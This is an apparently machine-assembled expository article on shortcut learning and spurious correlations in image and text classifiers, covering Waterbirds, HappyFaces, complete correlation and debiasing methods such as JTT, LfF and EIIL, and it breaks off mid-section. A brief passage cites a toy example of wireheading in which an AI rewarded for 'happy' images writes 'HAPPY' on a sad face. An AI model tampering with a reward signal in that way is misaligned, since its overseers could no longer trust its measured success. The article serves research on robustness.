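# Imperfect and complete spurious correlation: detecting shortcuts with and without counterexamples in the training data

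## Shortcuts, intended features and groups in training data

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the designers did not mean the model to use. A model that relies on a shortcut performs well while the feature still predicts the answer and fails when it no longer does. The link between the feature and the answer is called a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that such links are called spurious because, although they exist in the training data, they tend to change when the data come from a new source. The survey also lists other names for the problem, including dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias, so papers on the same subject often share little vocabulary.

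Shortcuts occur in text as well as in images. In one well-known task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first. The crowd workers who wrote the training sentences often used words like "never" in contradictions, so a model can score well by looking for negation and mostly ignoring what the sentences mean.

How to detect a shortcut depends a lot on whether the training data contain examples on which it fails. If they do, methods such as Just Train Twice search for those examples among the mistakes of a first model. Without such examples, the shortcut fits the labels exactly as well as the intended feature does.

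### Classifiers and average loss

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a label $y$ from a fixed list. When the classifier is a neural network, the function has many adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training adjusts them until the outputs agree with the labels on a set of examples. A loss function $\ell$ measures the disagreement. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

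The standard training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

This formula contains only inputs, labels and parameters. It has no term for which part of $x$ a prediction came from, or why that part goes with the label. Using any feature that makes the labels easier to predict lowers the average, so training rewards it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on new data from the same source as the training data. The same reliance can hurt performance when the source changes.

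### The Waterbirds dataset

Most research on shortcuts uses a handful of benchmarks. The best known is probably Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for this research in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs annotated by species, cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a new background. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, while the remaining 5% of each are on the other background.

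A group is a combination of a label and a value of the shortcut, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, divides the 4,795 training pictures into 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

The kind of bird is the intended feature, the property that the designers want the model to use. Many papers call it the core feature. The background is the shortcut, which the same papers tend to call the spurious or bias feature. A conflict case is an input for which the two features predict different labels, such as a mallard in a bamboo forest, regardless of the label it was given. A counterexample is a conflict case in the training set whose label matches the intended feature. Papers usually call this a "minority" or "bias-conflicting" example.

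A conflict case is a counterexample only if it appears in the training set with the correct label. A mallard in a forest that appears only in the test set is a conflict case but not a counterexample, because the model never trains on it. If the same image is in the training set but labelled "landbird", it is still a conflict case, but it supports the shortcut. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that Waterbirds contains labelling errors. Nearly everyone treats the labels as correct, and on that basis Waterbirds has 56 + 184 = 240 counterexamples. Its counterexample rate, α, is 240 out of 4,795, or 5.0%.

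The group sizes determine how much a classifier can reduce its training loss by using the background alone. A classifier that ignores the picture and always gives "waterbird" a probability of 23%, the share of waterbirds in the training set, has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.54. Waterbirds make up 1.6% of the pictures with a land background and 85% of those with a water background. A classifier that uses only the background and outputs those two percentages has an average loss of 0.17, a reduction of more than two thirds. If it has to choose one label per picture, it gets 95.0% of the training set right.

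### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

That background-only classifier would also get every single counterexample wrong. An average barely registers this, since missing all 56 waterbirds on land costs only 1.2 percentage points. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy as well. They compute the accuracy separately for each group $g$ and keep the lowest figure:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid g\right]$$

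Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set, so that the rare groups would have enough pictures to measure accuracy reliably. When they report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set, so the average still describes performance on data with the same mix of groups as the training data.

A ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on other photographs and fine-tuned with ordinary ERM had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. With a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, the average fell to 95.7% and the worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. Comparing the two networks by average accuracy alone would show a difference of less than two points and miss the 38.7-point drop in the worst group.

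Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained their own ERM model on the same pictures and reported its accuracy for each group in *Just Train Twice*. The last column of the table shows the result of applying those accuracies to 4,795 new pictures with the same group proportions as the training data.

| Group | Training pictures | Test accuracy (Liu and colleagues) | Expected mistakes in 4,795 new pictures |
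|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% | 24.5 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% | 39.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% | 49.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% | 15.3 |

The model misclassifies more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land, yet they account for about 15 of its 128 expected mistakes. Waterbirds on water, which it classifies accurately, account for more than twice as many. Its overall accuracy is 97.3%, the same to one decimal place as that of Sagawa and colleagues' network, even though its worst-group accuracy is 72.6% and theirs is 60.0%. Liu and colleagues chose their training settings with the worst group in mind, which probably explains much of this gap.

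Training accuracy is even less informative. Sagawa and colleagues' network, trained to convergence, classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, yet such a network can still fail on new pictures of waterbirds on land. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to memorisation. A network with far more parameters than it needs can use the background to classify the great majority of pictures and fit the exceptions one at a time, using details that don't recur in other pictures. Fitting 240 exceptions this way takes less memorising than relying on a noisier intended feature and memorising every picture it misclassifies.

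They tested the idea on synthetic data in which 90% of the examples obeyed the shortcut and the shortcut was much less noisy than the intended feature. Even with extra weight on the rare groups, large models reached zero training error but got around 55% of the worst group wrong at test time, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When they replaced the shortcut with pure noise, large models no longer did worse than small ones. This is fairly direct evidence that the shortcut, and not size alone, caused the errors, though the models in this experiment were much simpler than a modern network.

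### Why the easier feature tends to come first

A network can come to rely on the background, even when the bird is also in the picture and predicts the label better, partly because of the order in which networks learn. Sagawa and colleagues also stopped their ERM training after a single pass through the data, when average test accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A pure background rule would score 95.0% and 0%, so the early network was close to this rule and learned most of what it came to know about birds later. Waterbirds are also the rarer label, and an undertrained network may neglect them for that reason too.

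Theoretical work gives several accounts of this order. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, start from the known result that the error of a very wide network splits into components that each shrink at their own exponential rate. They show for linear networks that components associated with large clusters of similar examples shrink faster and keep more influence on the output after training. On this account, the network learns the background first in good part because thousands of pictures share it. In experiments on more realistic networks, they found that shortcuts predicted the label less well than the intended features but were more "available", their term for lining up closely with the components that a network learns fastest.

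*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a theorem for a similar simplified setting. At the start of training, the network learns the shortcut faster than the intended feature if the strength of the shortcut's signal, multiplied by the shortcut's correlation with the label, exceeds the strength of the intended feature's signal. The correlation is 0.9 if the shortcut and the label agree 95% of the time. Fewer counterexamples raise the correlation, which makes the condition easier to meet.

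Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, approach the matter through description length. They treat learning as an attempt to transmit the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule $p$ has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of examples $N$:

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. "Water means waterbird" is a short rule, but every counterexample adds extra bits. A rule about bills, feet and plumage takes much longer to describe but adds fewer extra bits. With little data, the short rule needs fewer bits in total. As $N$ grows, the extra bits add up, and eventually the longer rule needs fewer in total. Marty and colleagues trained networks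 on handwritten digits with an added colour shortcut, and the networks changed from one feature to the other along the path that the theory predicts. Whether a network prefers the easy feature therefore depends on how much data there is and how often that feature is wrong.

Which feature a model favours also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the classic method, with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features at more even rates. The task was again handwritten digits, but this time the shortcut was a single pixel that indicated the label. Gradient descent concentrated on whichever feature was dominant, so it did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated, and worse when the pixel was bright. Learning easy features first is thus a strong tendency of common training methods, and a detail as minor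 as the brightness of a pixel can change which feature is easy.

### Taking the counterexamples away

In the description-length account, only the 240 counterexamples make the background rule longer to describe than the bird rule. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured what happens without them. They took CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models trained to match images with text, and trained a linear classifier on top of each, once on the usual Waterbirds mixture and once on a version with no counterexamples. The test pictures were the same both times. Worst-group accuracy fell from 61.6% to 24.5% with CLIP and from 67.4% to 21.9% with SigLIP 2. Without any Waterbirds training, the two models did better than the classifiers trained without counterexamples, with a worst-group accuracy of about 51% from matching the pictures to text descriptions.

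Zaazou and Thomas could see this drop because their test set contained many waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A developer who has only the training set can't run that check. What changes for that developer when the 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water are removed from the training set?

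## When a spurious correlation counts as complete

Without those 240 pictures, every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. A rule that uses only the background and a rule that uses only the bird both get all 4,555 remaining pictures right, so the developer has no reason based on the labels to prefer either rule.

Some benchmarks have this property from the start. The company Aligned AI published HappyFaces to test how image classifiers handle ambiguous training data. It consists of photographs of faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A separate set contains all four combinations but has no labels. Entrants must use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word.

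In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, who works at Aligned AI, describes a setup of this kind as a toy model of wireheading, in which an AI collects its reward by tampering with whatever signals success. An AI rewarded for "happy" images could write "HAPPY" on a picture of a miserable face. The labelled part of HappyFaces has no examples that show whether the label follows the face or the word, whereas Waterbirds has 240 that show the label follows the bird rather than the background. The right answer for HappyFaces isn't obvious, since somebody might want a classifier that reads text.

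### The formal definition

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define a concept as a function $C$ that assigns a label to every input. The kind of bird is one concept and the kind of background is another. Labelled training examples come from a source distribution $p_S$. The inputs that the model meets later come from a target distribution $p_T$ and have no labels. Let $C_1$ be the intended concept, let $C_2, \ldots, C_F$ be the other candidates, and let $\rho$ be the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The spurious correlation is complete when, for every pair of different candidates,

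$$\rho_{p_S}(C_1(x), y) = 1, \qquad \rho_{p_S}(C_i(x), C_j(x)) = 1, \qquad \rho_{p_T}(C_i(x), C_j(x)) < 1$$

For labels with two values, a correlation of 1 means that the two quantities agree on every input the source can produce. The condition on the target is needed because relying on the wrong feature does no harm if it always occurs together with the right one. For example, a classifier that recognised birds by their feathers instead of their beaks would cause no trouble as long as every bird had both.

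The counterexample rate α can be written in similar terms. If $c(x)$ is the label that the intended feature predicts and $s(x)$ is the label that the shortcut predicts, then

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,s(x_i) \neq c(x_i)\ \text{and}\ y_i = c(x_i)\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, call this share the bias-ratio, and they also write it $\rho$. A $\rho$ of 0 in their paper therefore describes the same situation as a $\rho$ of 1 in that of Daniels and colleagues. In the full Waterbirds training set, the correlation between bird and background is 0.87.

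*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) puts complete correlation at one end of a scale. It considers the set of all rules whose average loss is at most a tolerance ε. If the loss is the share of mistakes, the background rule enters this set at an ε of about 5% in full Waterbirds, and at zero when the counterexamples are removed.

α describes the labelled training data. Daniels and colleagues use a different quantity, the mix rate, for the share of target inputs on which the concepts disagree. In HappyFaces, α is always 0, while the benchmark scores entrants at mix rates from 0% to 30% in the unlabelled photographs. ACE, the algorithm that Daniels and colleagues propose, learns from such unlabelled conflict cases.

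A conflict case need not look unfamiliar. A mallard in a bamboo forest combines two things that the model may know well. *What is Missing?* (2026) gives a medical example in which every benign skin-lesion image in the training set contained a colourful patch. The trained model failed when there were no patches, although a lesion without one is an ordinary input, and also when the patches were on the malignant images instead. By contrast, a gull of a species missing from the training set, pictured over the ocean, is new to the model, but bird and background still both point to "waterbird". Daniels and colleagues also warn that a detector for unfamiliar inputs could flag examples from a new domain on which the concepts still agree.

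### Which features, which label and which data

Whether a correlation is complete depends on which features someone compares. In Armstrong's example, each image shows one handwritten digit above another, and the two are always both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of a zero also works quite well as a feature, as do hundreds of other fragments, and the labels don't distinguish between these features.

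Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain keeps getting longer, so any goal an AI has learned could in principle stay the same or reverse once the chain gains another block. All past data fit both versions. Armstrong agreed that concepts split in this way constantly, but he would ignore such a reversal unless he saw some hint of it in the evidence. Every finite dataset therefore contains some complete correlations, and the definition is useful only after people have chosen the features they care about.

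A classifier could also combine two features in a mixed rule. It could answer "waterbird" only if the picture has both a waterbird and water, or whenever it has at least one of them. The table shows how many training mistakes each rule makes on three versions of Waterbirds.

| Condition for answering "waterbird" | All 4,795 pictures | Without the 56 waterbirds on land | Without all 240 counterexamples |
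|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water background | 240 | 184 | 0 |
| Both | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | 184 | 184 | 0 |

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses the middle version, with those 4,739 pictures as labelled training data and the 56 waterbirds on land as unlabelled target data. The remaining 184 landbirds on water are counterexamples to the plain background rule, so α is 3.9%. The "both" rule still fits every training label, so its correlation with the bird rule is complete, even though it would get every waterbird on land wrong.

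Classifiers can also combine features in different proportions. Lee and colleagues made a toy problem in which the training points lay in two opposite quadrants of a plane, so the horizontal and vertical coordinates predicted the label equally well. They trained a network with 20 outputs to fit the labels but differ from one another away from the training data, and the outputs spread over the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the data. The classifiers that Zaazou and Thomas trained without counterexamples probably combined features too, since a classifier that used only the background would have got every example in the worst group wrong.

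If someone relabelled every Waterbirds picture by its background, the bird would become the shortcut, and the same 240 pictures would be its counterexamples. The choice of data matters just as much, because it can make a correlation complete. For one experiment, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) kept only restaurant reviews that were positive and mentioned ambiance, or negative and did not mention it. In the resulting 4,038 training reviews, mentioning ambiance predicted the sentiment perfectly. The test set had 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern.

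Asking whether a training set "has counterexamples" can conflate four questions: whether a conflict case occurs in the data, whether its label follows the intended feature, whether it influences what the model learns, and whether anyone can find it. Only the first two matter in deciding whether the correlation is complete, but a developer needs a good answer to all four.

### A sample without counterexamples

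The definition is about a distribution, but a developer has a finite sample from it. If each example independently has probability α of being a counterexample, the chance that $n$ examples include none is

$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

At the Waterbirds counterexample rate of 5%, the chance of drawing 4,795 pictures without a counterexample is about $10^{-107}$. If the rate α is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 62%, so the correlation is probably complete in the sample although it is imperfect in the population.

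The developer would need about 30,000 pictures for a 95% chance of getting at least one counterexample. After checking 4,795 pictures and finding none, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that α is below about 1 in 1,600, which still allows about 600 conflict cases in a million new pictures from the same source. The developer can also run this check only if they already suspect the background.

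Collecting more data from the same source will eventually produce counterexamples to a spurious correlation, unless the correlation is complete in the population as well as in the sample. For example, if Aligned AI added a million labelled photographs to HappyFaces using the same procedure, every smiling face would still have "HAPPY" written on it.

Very small classes can produce a one-sided version of the problem by accident. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a two-valued feature that is unrelated to the class and takes each value half the time. The probability that all $n$ examples of the rare class share the same value is $2^{1-n}$. This is 1 for a single example and 1 in 512 for ten, so about two out of 1,000 irrelevant features would match across all ten by chance. About half of the common class's examples also have that value, which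 usually reveals the coincidence. But those examples are still consistent with a rule that requires both the real feature and the accidental one, just as the 184 landbirds on water are consistent with the "both" rule.

Class imbalance is separate from complete spurious correlation. Without its counterexamples, Waterbirds is 77% landbirds. Discarding landbirds until the classes were equal would still leave bird type and background perfectly correlated.

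### Conflict cases with the wrong label

Suppose someone put the 240 pictures back into the training set but labelled them by background. α would still be 0, because no conflict case would be labelled by its bird. But the correlation would not be complete, because bird and background would disagree on 240 training pictures. This would be worse for the developer than leaving the pictures out. The background rule would make no mistakes and the bird rule would make 240, so the labels would favour the shortcut. An evaluator who approves a wrong answer because it sounds right produces a label of this kind.

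Coloured MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in two colours, has such labels by design. According to *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), its makers flip a quarter of the labels at random, then make the colour correlate with the resulting label. When the colour matches the label 80% of the time, colour and digit disagree on 35% of the images. This 35% consists of 20% where the label matches the colour and 15% where it matches the digit. Despite the many counterexamples, a perfect colour classifier scores 80% on the training labels, while a perfect digit classifier scores 75%.

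Label noise and counterexamples are easy to confuse, because the difference depends on which concept the labels are meant to represent. Daniels and colleagues point out in a footnote that an imperfect correlation is the same as biased labelling if one treats the spurious concept as the true one. If the Waterbirds labels were meant to describe backgrounds, for example, the 240 counterexamples would be labelling errors.

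Genuine errors may be about as common. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports an error rate of about 4% for the species labels in CUB, the source of the bird images in Waterbirds. Many of these errors are presumably mix-ups between similar species that don't change whether a bird is labeled a waterbird or a landbird.

Other errors affect whole species. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes a list that sorts the CUB species into "water" and "land". It puts the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee under "water", though none of them is a waterbird. The Green-tailed Towhee is under "land". All three names under "water" contain the letters "tern", and terns are among the seabirds that Liu and colleagues list for Waterbirds. A text search for "tern" probably caused the errors.

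Mistakes like these distort α. If a meadowlark on a forest background is mislabeled "waterbird", it looks like a counterexample when groups are counted by label and background, even though the bird and the background both point to "landbird". If the same mislabeled bird is on a lake, the bird and the background do conflict, but the label matches the background.

### Counterexamples with little influence on the model

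A correctly labelled counterexample rules out the pure background rule, but it doesn't force a network to learn about birds. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, using synthetic data in which the shortcut agreed with 90% of the labels and was easier to learn than the intended feature. When the inputs contained only these two features, the model learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the intended feature to fit the remaining 10%, and did well on new counterexamples. When the researchers kept the same counterexample rate but added random details that differed from one example to the next, the model used those details to memorise the counterexamples and failed on new ones.

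They also proved a version of this for linear models. With enough random details and a strong enough shortcut, the model classifies every training example correctly, and its predictions on new inputs follow the shortcut with probability approaching 1.

A network may also leave the counterexamples misclassified, as if they were noise. The early-stopped network of Sagawa and colleagues classified only 7.1% of the worst group correctly, even in the training set. When they kept the early stopping but minimised the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, worst-group test accuracy rose from 6.7% to 86.0%. This method requires knowing the group of each training picture. The result shows that the pictures contained the necessary information, but ordinary training made little use of it. The method cannot help under complete correlation because the groups that need more weight are empty.

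*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a network between these extremes. It correctly classified 47.8% of the landbirds on water in training and 35.7% in testing. For waterbirds on land, the figures were 69.6% and 57.0%. The researchers then switched off the few channels (groups of units in an image network) to which the loss was most sensitive. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 percentage points in the rare groups and by at most 2.2 points in the common ones. They take this as evidence that a handful of channels hold the memorised exceptions. The contrast is weaker in absolute numbers, since 12% of the 184 landbirds on water is 22 pictures and 2.2% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water is 23.

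### Whether anyone can find them

Sagawa and colleagues could give the rare groups more weight because they had built the dataset and knew each picture's background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* notes that developers typically don't have group labels. The paper also finds that widely used scores for choosing informative training examples depend largely on the shortcut, so they are a poor measure of how hard the intended feature is to learn from each example.

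Mertia and colleagues looked for counterexamples in UrbanCars, a benchmark of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and another object in the scene. They used a pretrained network to measure the similarity between training pictures with different labels. Of the 16.0 million such pairs, 18.1% had at least one shortcut in common. Among the 986 pairs above a high similarity threshold, 94.8% did. If two correctly labelled pictures from different classes share a background that is typical of one class, the picture from the other class is a counterexample to the background rule. Similarity therefore narrows the search without anyone having to name the shortcut, although it doesn't show which picture in the pair is the counterexample. The 4,555 Waterbirds pictures without counterexamples contain no pair with different labels and the same kind of background, because waterbirds and landbirds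 never share one.

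## Methods that find counterexamples through a first model's mistakes

A developer can also search for counterexamples by training a model that relies on the shortcut and collecting the training pictures it gets wrong. This doesn't require the developer to suspect beforehand that the background is a shortcut.

These methods work because networks learn an easy shortcut before the intended feature. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks to name handwritten digits, most of which had a colour typical of that digit. The loss on these digits quickly dropped to almost zero. The loss on the counterexamples, which had other colours, rose at first and began to fall only after that. When the researchers made colour the label and the digit the shortcut, the two loss curves were almost identical, and the network reached 99.97% accuracy on data where digit and colour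 were unrelated. So counterexamples stand out by their higher loss when the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature, which is also when the shortcut does harm.

Three methods from 2020 and 2021 turn this signal into a training procedure: Just Train Twice (JTT), Learning from Failure (LfF) and Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL). Researchers usually compare them with a fourth method that has the group labels from the start.

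### Group DRO, for when the groups are known

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the method with which Sagawa and colleagues rescued their early-stopped Waterbirds network. It minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, increases the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and takes a training step whose size is proportional to the group's weight.

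Concentrating on the worst group may achieve very little with ordinary training settings. A network that memorises every training picture has almost no loss in any group, so no group stands out as the worst. Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds this way. On CelebA they got 41.1%, the same as with ERM. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, with 162,770 in the training set. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, since 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Blond men are usually the worst group.

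A strong penalty on large parameter values, which prevents the network from memorising everything, raised the two figures to 84.6% and 86.7%. Sagawa and colleagues then added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which makes training focus more on small groups, where networks overfit most. With this term and a wider search over training settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

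### Just Train Twice

JTT replaces the group labels with the mistakes of a first model. Liu and colleagues train a network $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ with ordinary ERM, stop it early, and collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set:

$$E = \{(x_i,y_i)\ :\ \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

They then train a second network from the same starting point on all the data, but multiply the loss of every example in the error set by a factor $\lambda$:

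$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta), \qquad w_i = \lambda\ \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E,\ \text{otherwise } 1$$

In the code, each example in the error set appears $\lambda$ times per pass through the data, so $\lambda = 1$ gives ERM. Stopping the first model's training early matters because a network that fits every training picture leaves an empty error set. The chosen stopping point was 60 passes for Waterbirds and one pass for CelebA, which is much larger.

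Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures, half of them waterbirds. The bird and the background agree in 950 pictures and conflict in the other 50, which show 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. If the first model uses only the background, it gets exactly those 50 wrong, and they become the error set. With a factor of $\lambda = 19$, they count as $50 \times 19 = 950$ pictures, as many as the pictures where the bird and the background agree.

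| Rule | Correct in the original data | Correct after upweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 950 of 1,900 (50%) |
| Bird only | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 1,900 of 1,900 (100%) |

After upweighting, the pictures with a water background count as 475 waterbirds and $25 \times 19 = 475$ landbirds, so the background carries no information about the label. A classifier that uses only the background can do no better than give both labels a probability of 50%, which results in an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69, up from 0.20 in the original data.

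The right factor in this example is the number of aligned pictures (those that obey the shortcut) divided by the number of counterexamples. The developer doesn't know this ratio, and a factor that is too large creates a new shortcut. With $\lambda = 100$, the counterexamples count as 5,000 pictures, so the background rule scores 16% and the reversed rule, "water means landbird", scores 84%. The bird rule still scores 100%, but if birds are hard for the network to learn, it might learn the reversed background rule instead.

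Waterbirds has nearly the same ratio as the example. A factor of 19 would raise the 184 landbirds on water to 3,496, against 3,498 on land, and the 56 waterbirds on land to 1,064, against 1,057 on water. Landbirds would still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Liu and colleagues searched over settings and selected $\lambda = 100$. Their error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land but also many pictures from other groups. Removing the waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut, from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six percentage points. The researchers suspect that these pictures compensate for the rarity of the waterbird label, which would mean that JTT partly corrects class imbalance.

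JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. The gain was smaller on the sentence-pair task with negation words (67.9% to 72.6%). On CivilComments, a set of online comments in which the label is toxicity and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.3%. Averaged over the four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

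JTT computes its error set once and keeps it fixed, and refreshing the set too often lowered its accuracy in tests. An older method, CVaR DRO, recomputes at every step which examples have the highest loss and trains on those. It reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds, and the share of waterbirds on land among its upweighted pictures kept fluctuating. Liu and colleagues then tried refreshing JTT's error set during the second training run. Refreshing it every 10 or 20 passes gave 77.1% and 72.1%, while every 50 passes gave 88.6%. They don't offer a theory of this. A likely reason is that once a model has begun to use the bird, its mistakes no longer identify the pictures whose background is misleading.

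### Learning from Failure

LfF trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased. An ordinary network is a poor detector because it learns some of the intended feature too. In one experiment by Nam and colleagues, a normally trained network still classified about half of the counterexamples correctly. To keep the first network $f_B$ from correcting itself, they replace its loss with generalised cross-entropy:

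$$\text{GCE}(p_y) = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla\,\text{GCE} = p_y^{\,q}\ \nabla\,\text{CE}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, CE is ordinary cross-entropy, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes CE. In the second formula, each picture's usual influence on training is multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$, which reduces it most for pictures that the network currently gets wrong.

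With two classes and ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient of a picture's loss with respect to the network's output is proportional to $1 - p_y$. The gradient is therefore nine times as large for a picture with $p_y = 0.1$ as for one with $p_y = 0.9$. With $q = 0.7$, it is only about twice as large. The biased network thus keeps reinforcing what it learned first and learns much less from the exceptions.

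The second network $f_D$ trains on the same pictures with ordinary cross-entropy, but each picture has a weight that compares the two networks' losses:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 75% for two pictures of waterbirds. One bird is on land, and the biased network gives "waterbird" only 5%, so the picture's weight is 0.91. The other is on water, and the biased network gives "waterbird" 95%, so that picture's weight is 0.15. Unlike JTT, LfF does not divide the pictures into counterexamples and the rest, and the weights change throughout training.

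When 1% of the coloured digits were counterexamples, LfF raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on test data where colour and digit were unrelated. Group DRO, which had labels for the colours, got 71.3%. LfF's gain depended on the biased loss used to train the first network. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with ordinary cross-entropy and changed nothing else, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than with no correction.

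LfF has done less well than JTT on more realistic data. In tests by Liu and colleagues, LfF's worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA. Nam and colleagues state that they assume counterexamples exist, and argue that this holds in real applications.

### Environment inference

EIIL, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, uses the first model's mistakes to divide the training data. It builds on invariant learning, a family of methods for data that come from several sources, or environments, such as different hospitals. A shortcut may predict the label better in one hospital than in another, whereas the intended feature should predict it equally well everywhere. If $\Phi(x)$ is what a model extracts from the input, the invariance condition for two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ is

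$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2\right]\quad\text{for every value } h$$

In words, examples with the same extracted value must have the same mix of labels in both environments. Developers usually have no environment labels, so EIIL looks for the split of the data on which a given first model, which the paper calls the reference model, most severely violates this condition. It then trains a second model to satisfy the condition across the two parts, or at least to perform well in both.

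To search for the division, a computer needs a number that measures the violation. EIIL borrows one from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an earlier method. IRM multiplies the model's output by a number $w$ and checks how the loss changes as $w$ moves away from 1. If making all the predictions more or less confident would reduce the loss in some environment, the model is not the best one for that environment. EIIL gives each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$ and adjusts these probabilities to make the slopes as steep as possible, while the reference model stays fixed:

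$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{e\in\{1,2\}}\left\|\nabla_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\right\|_{\,w=1}$$

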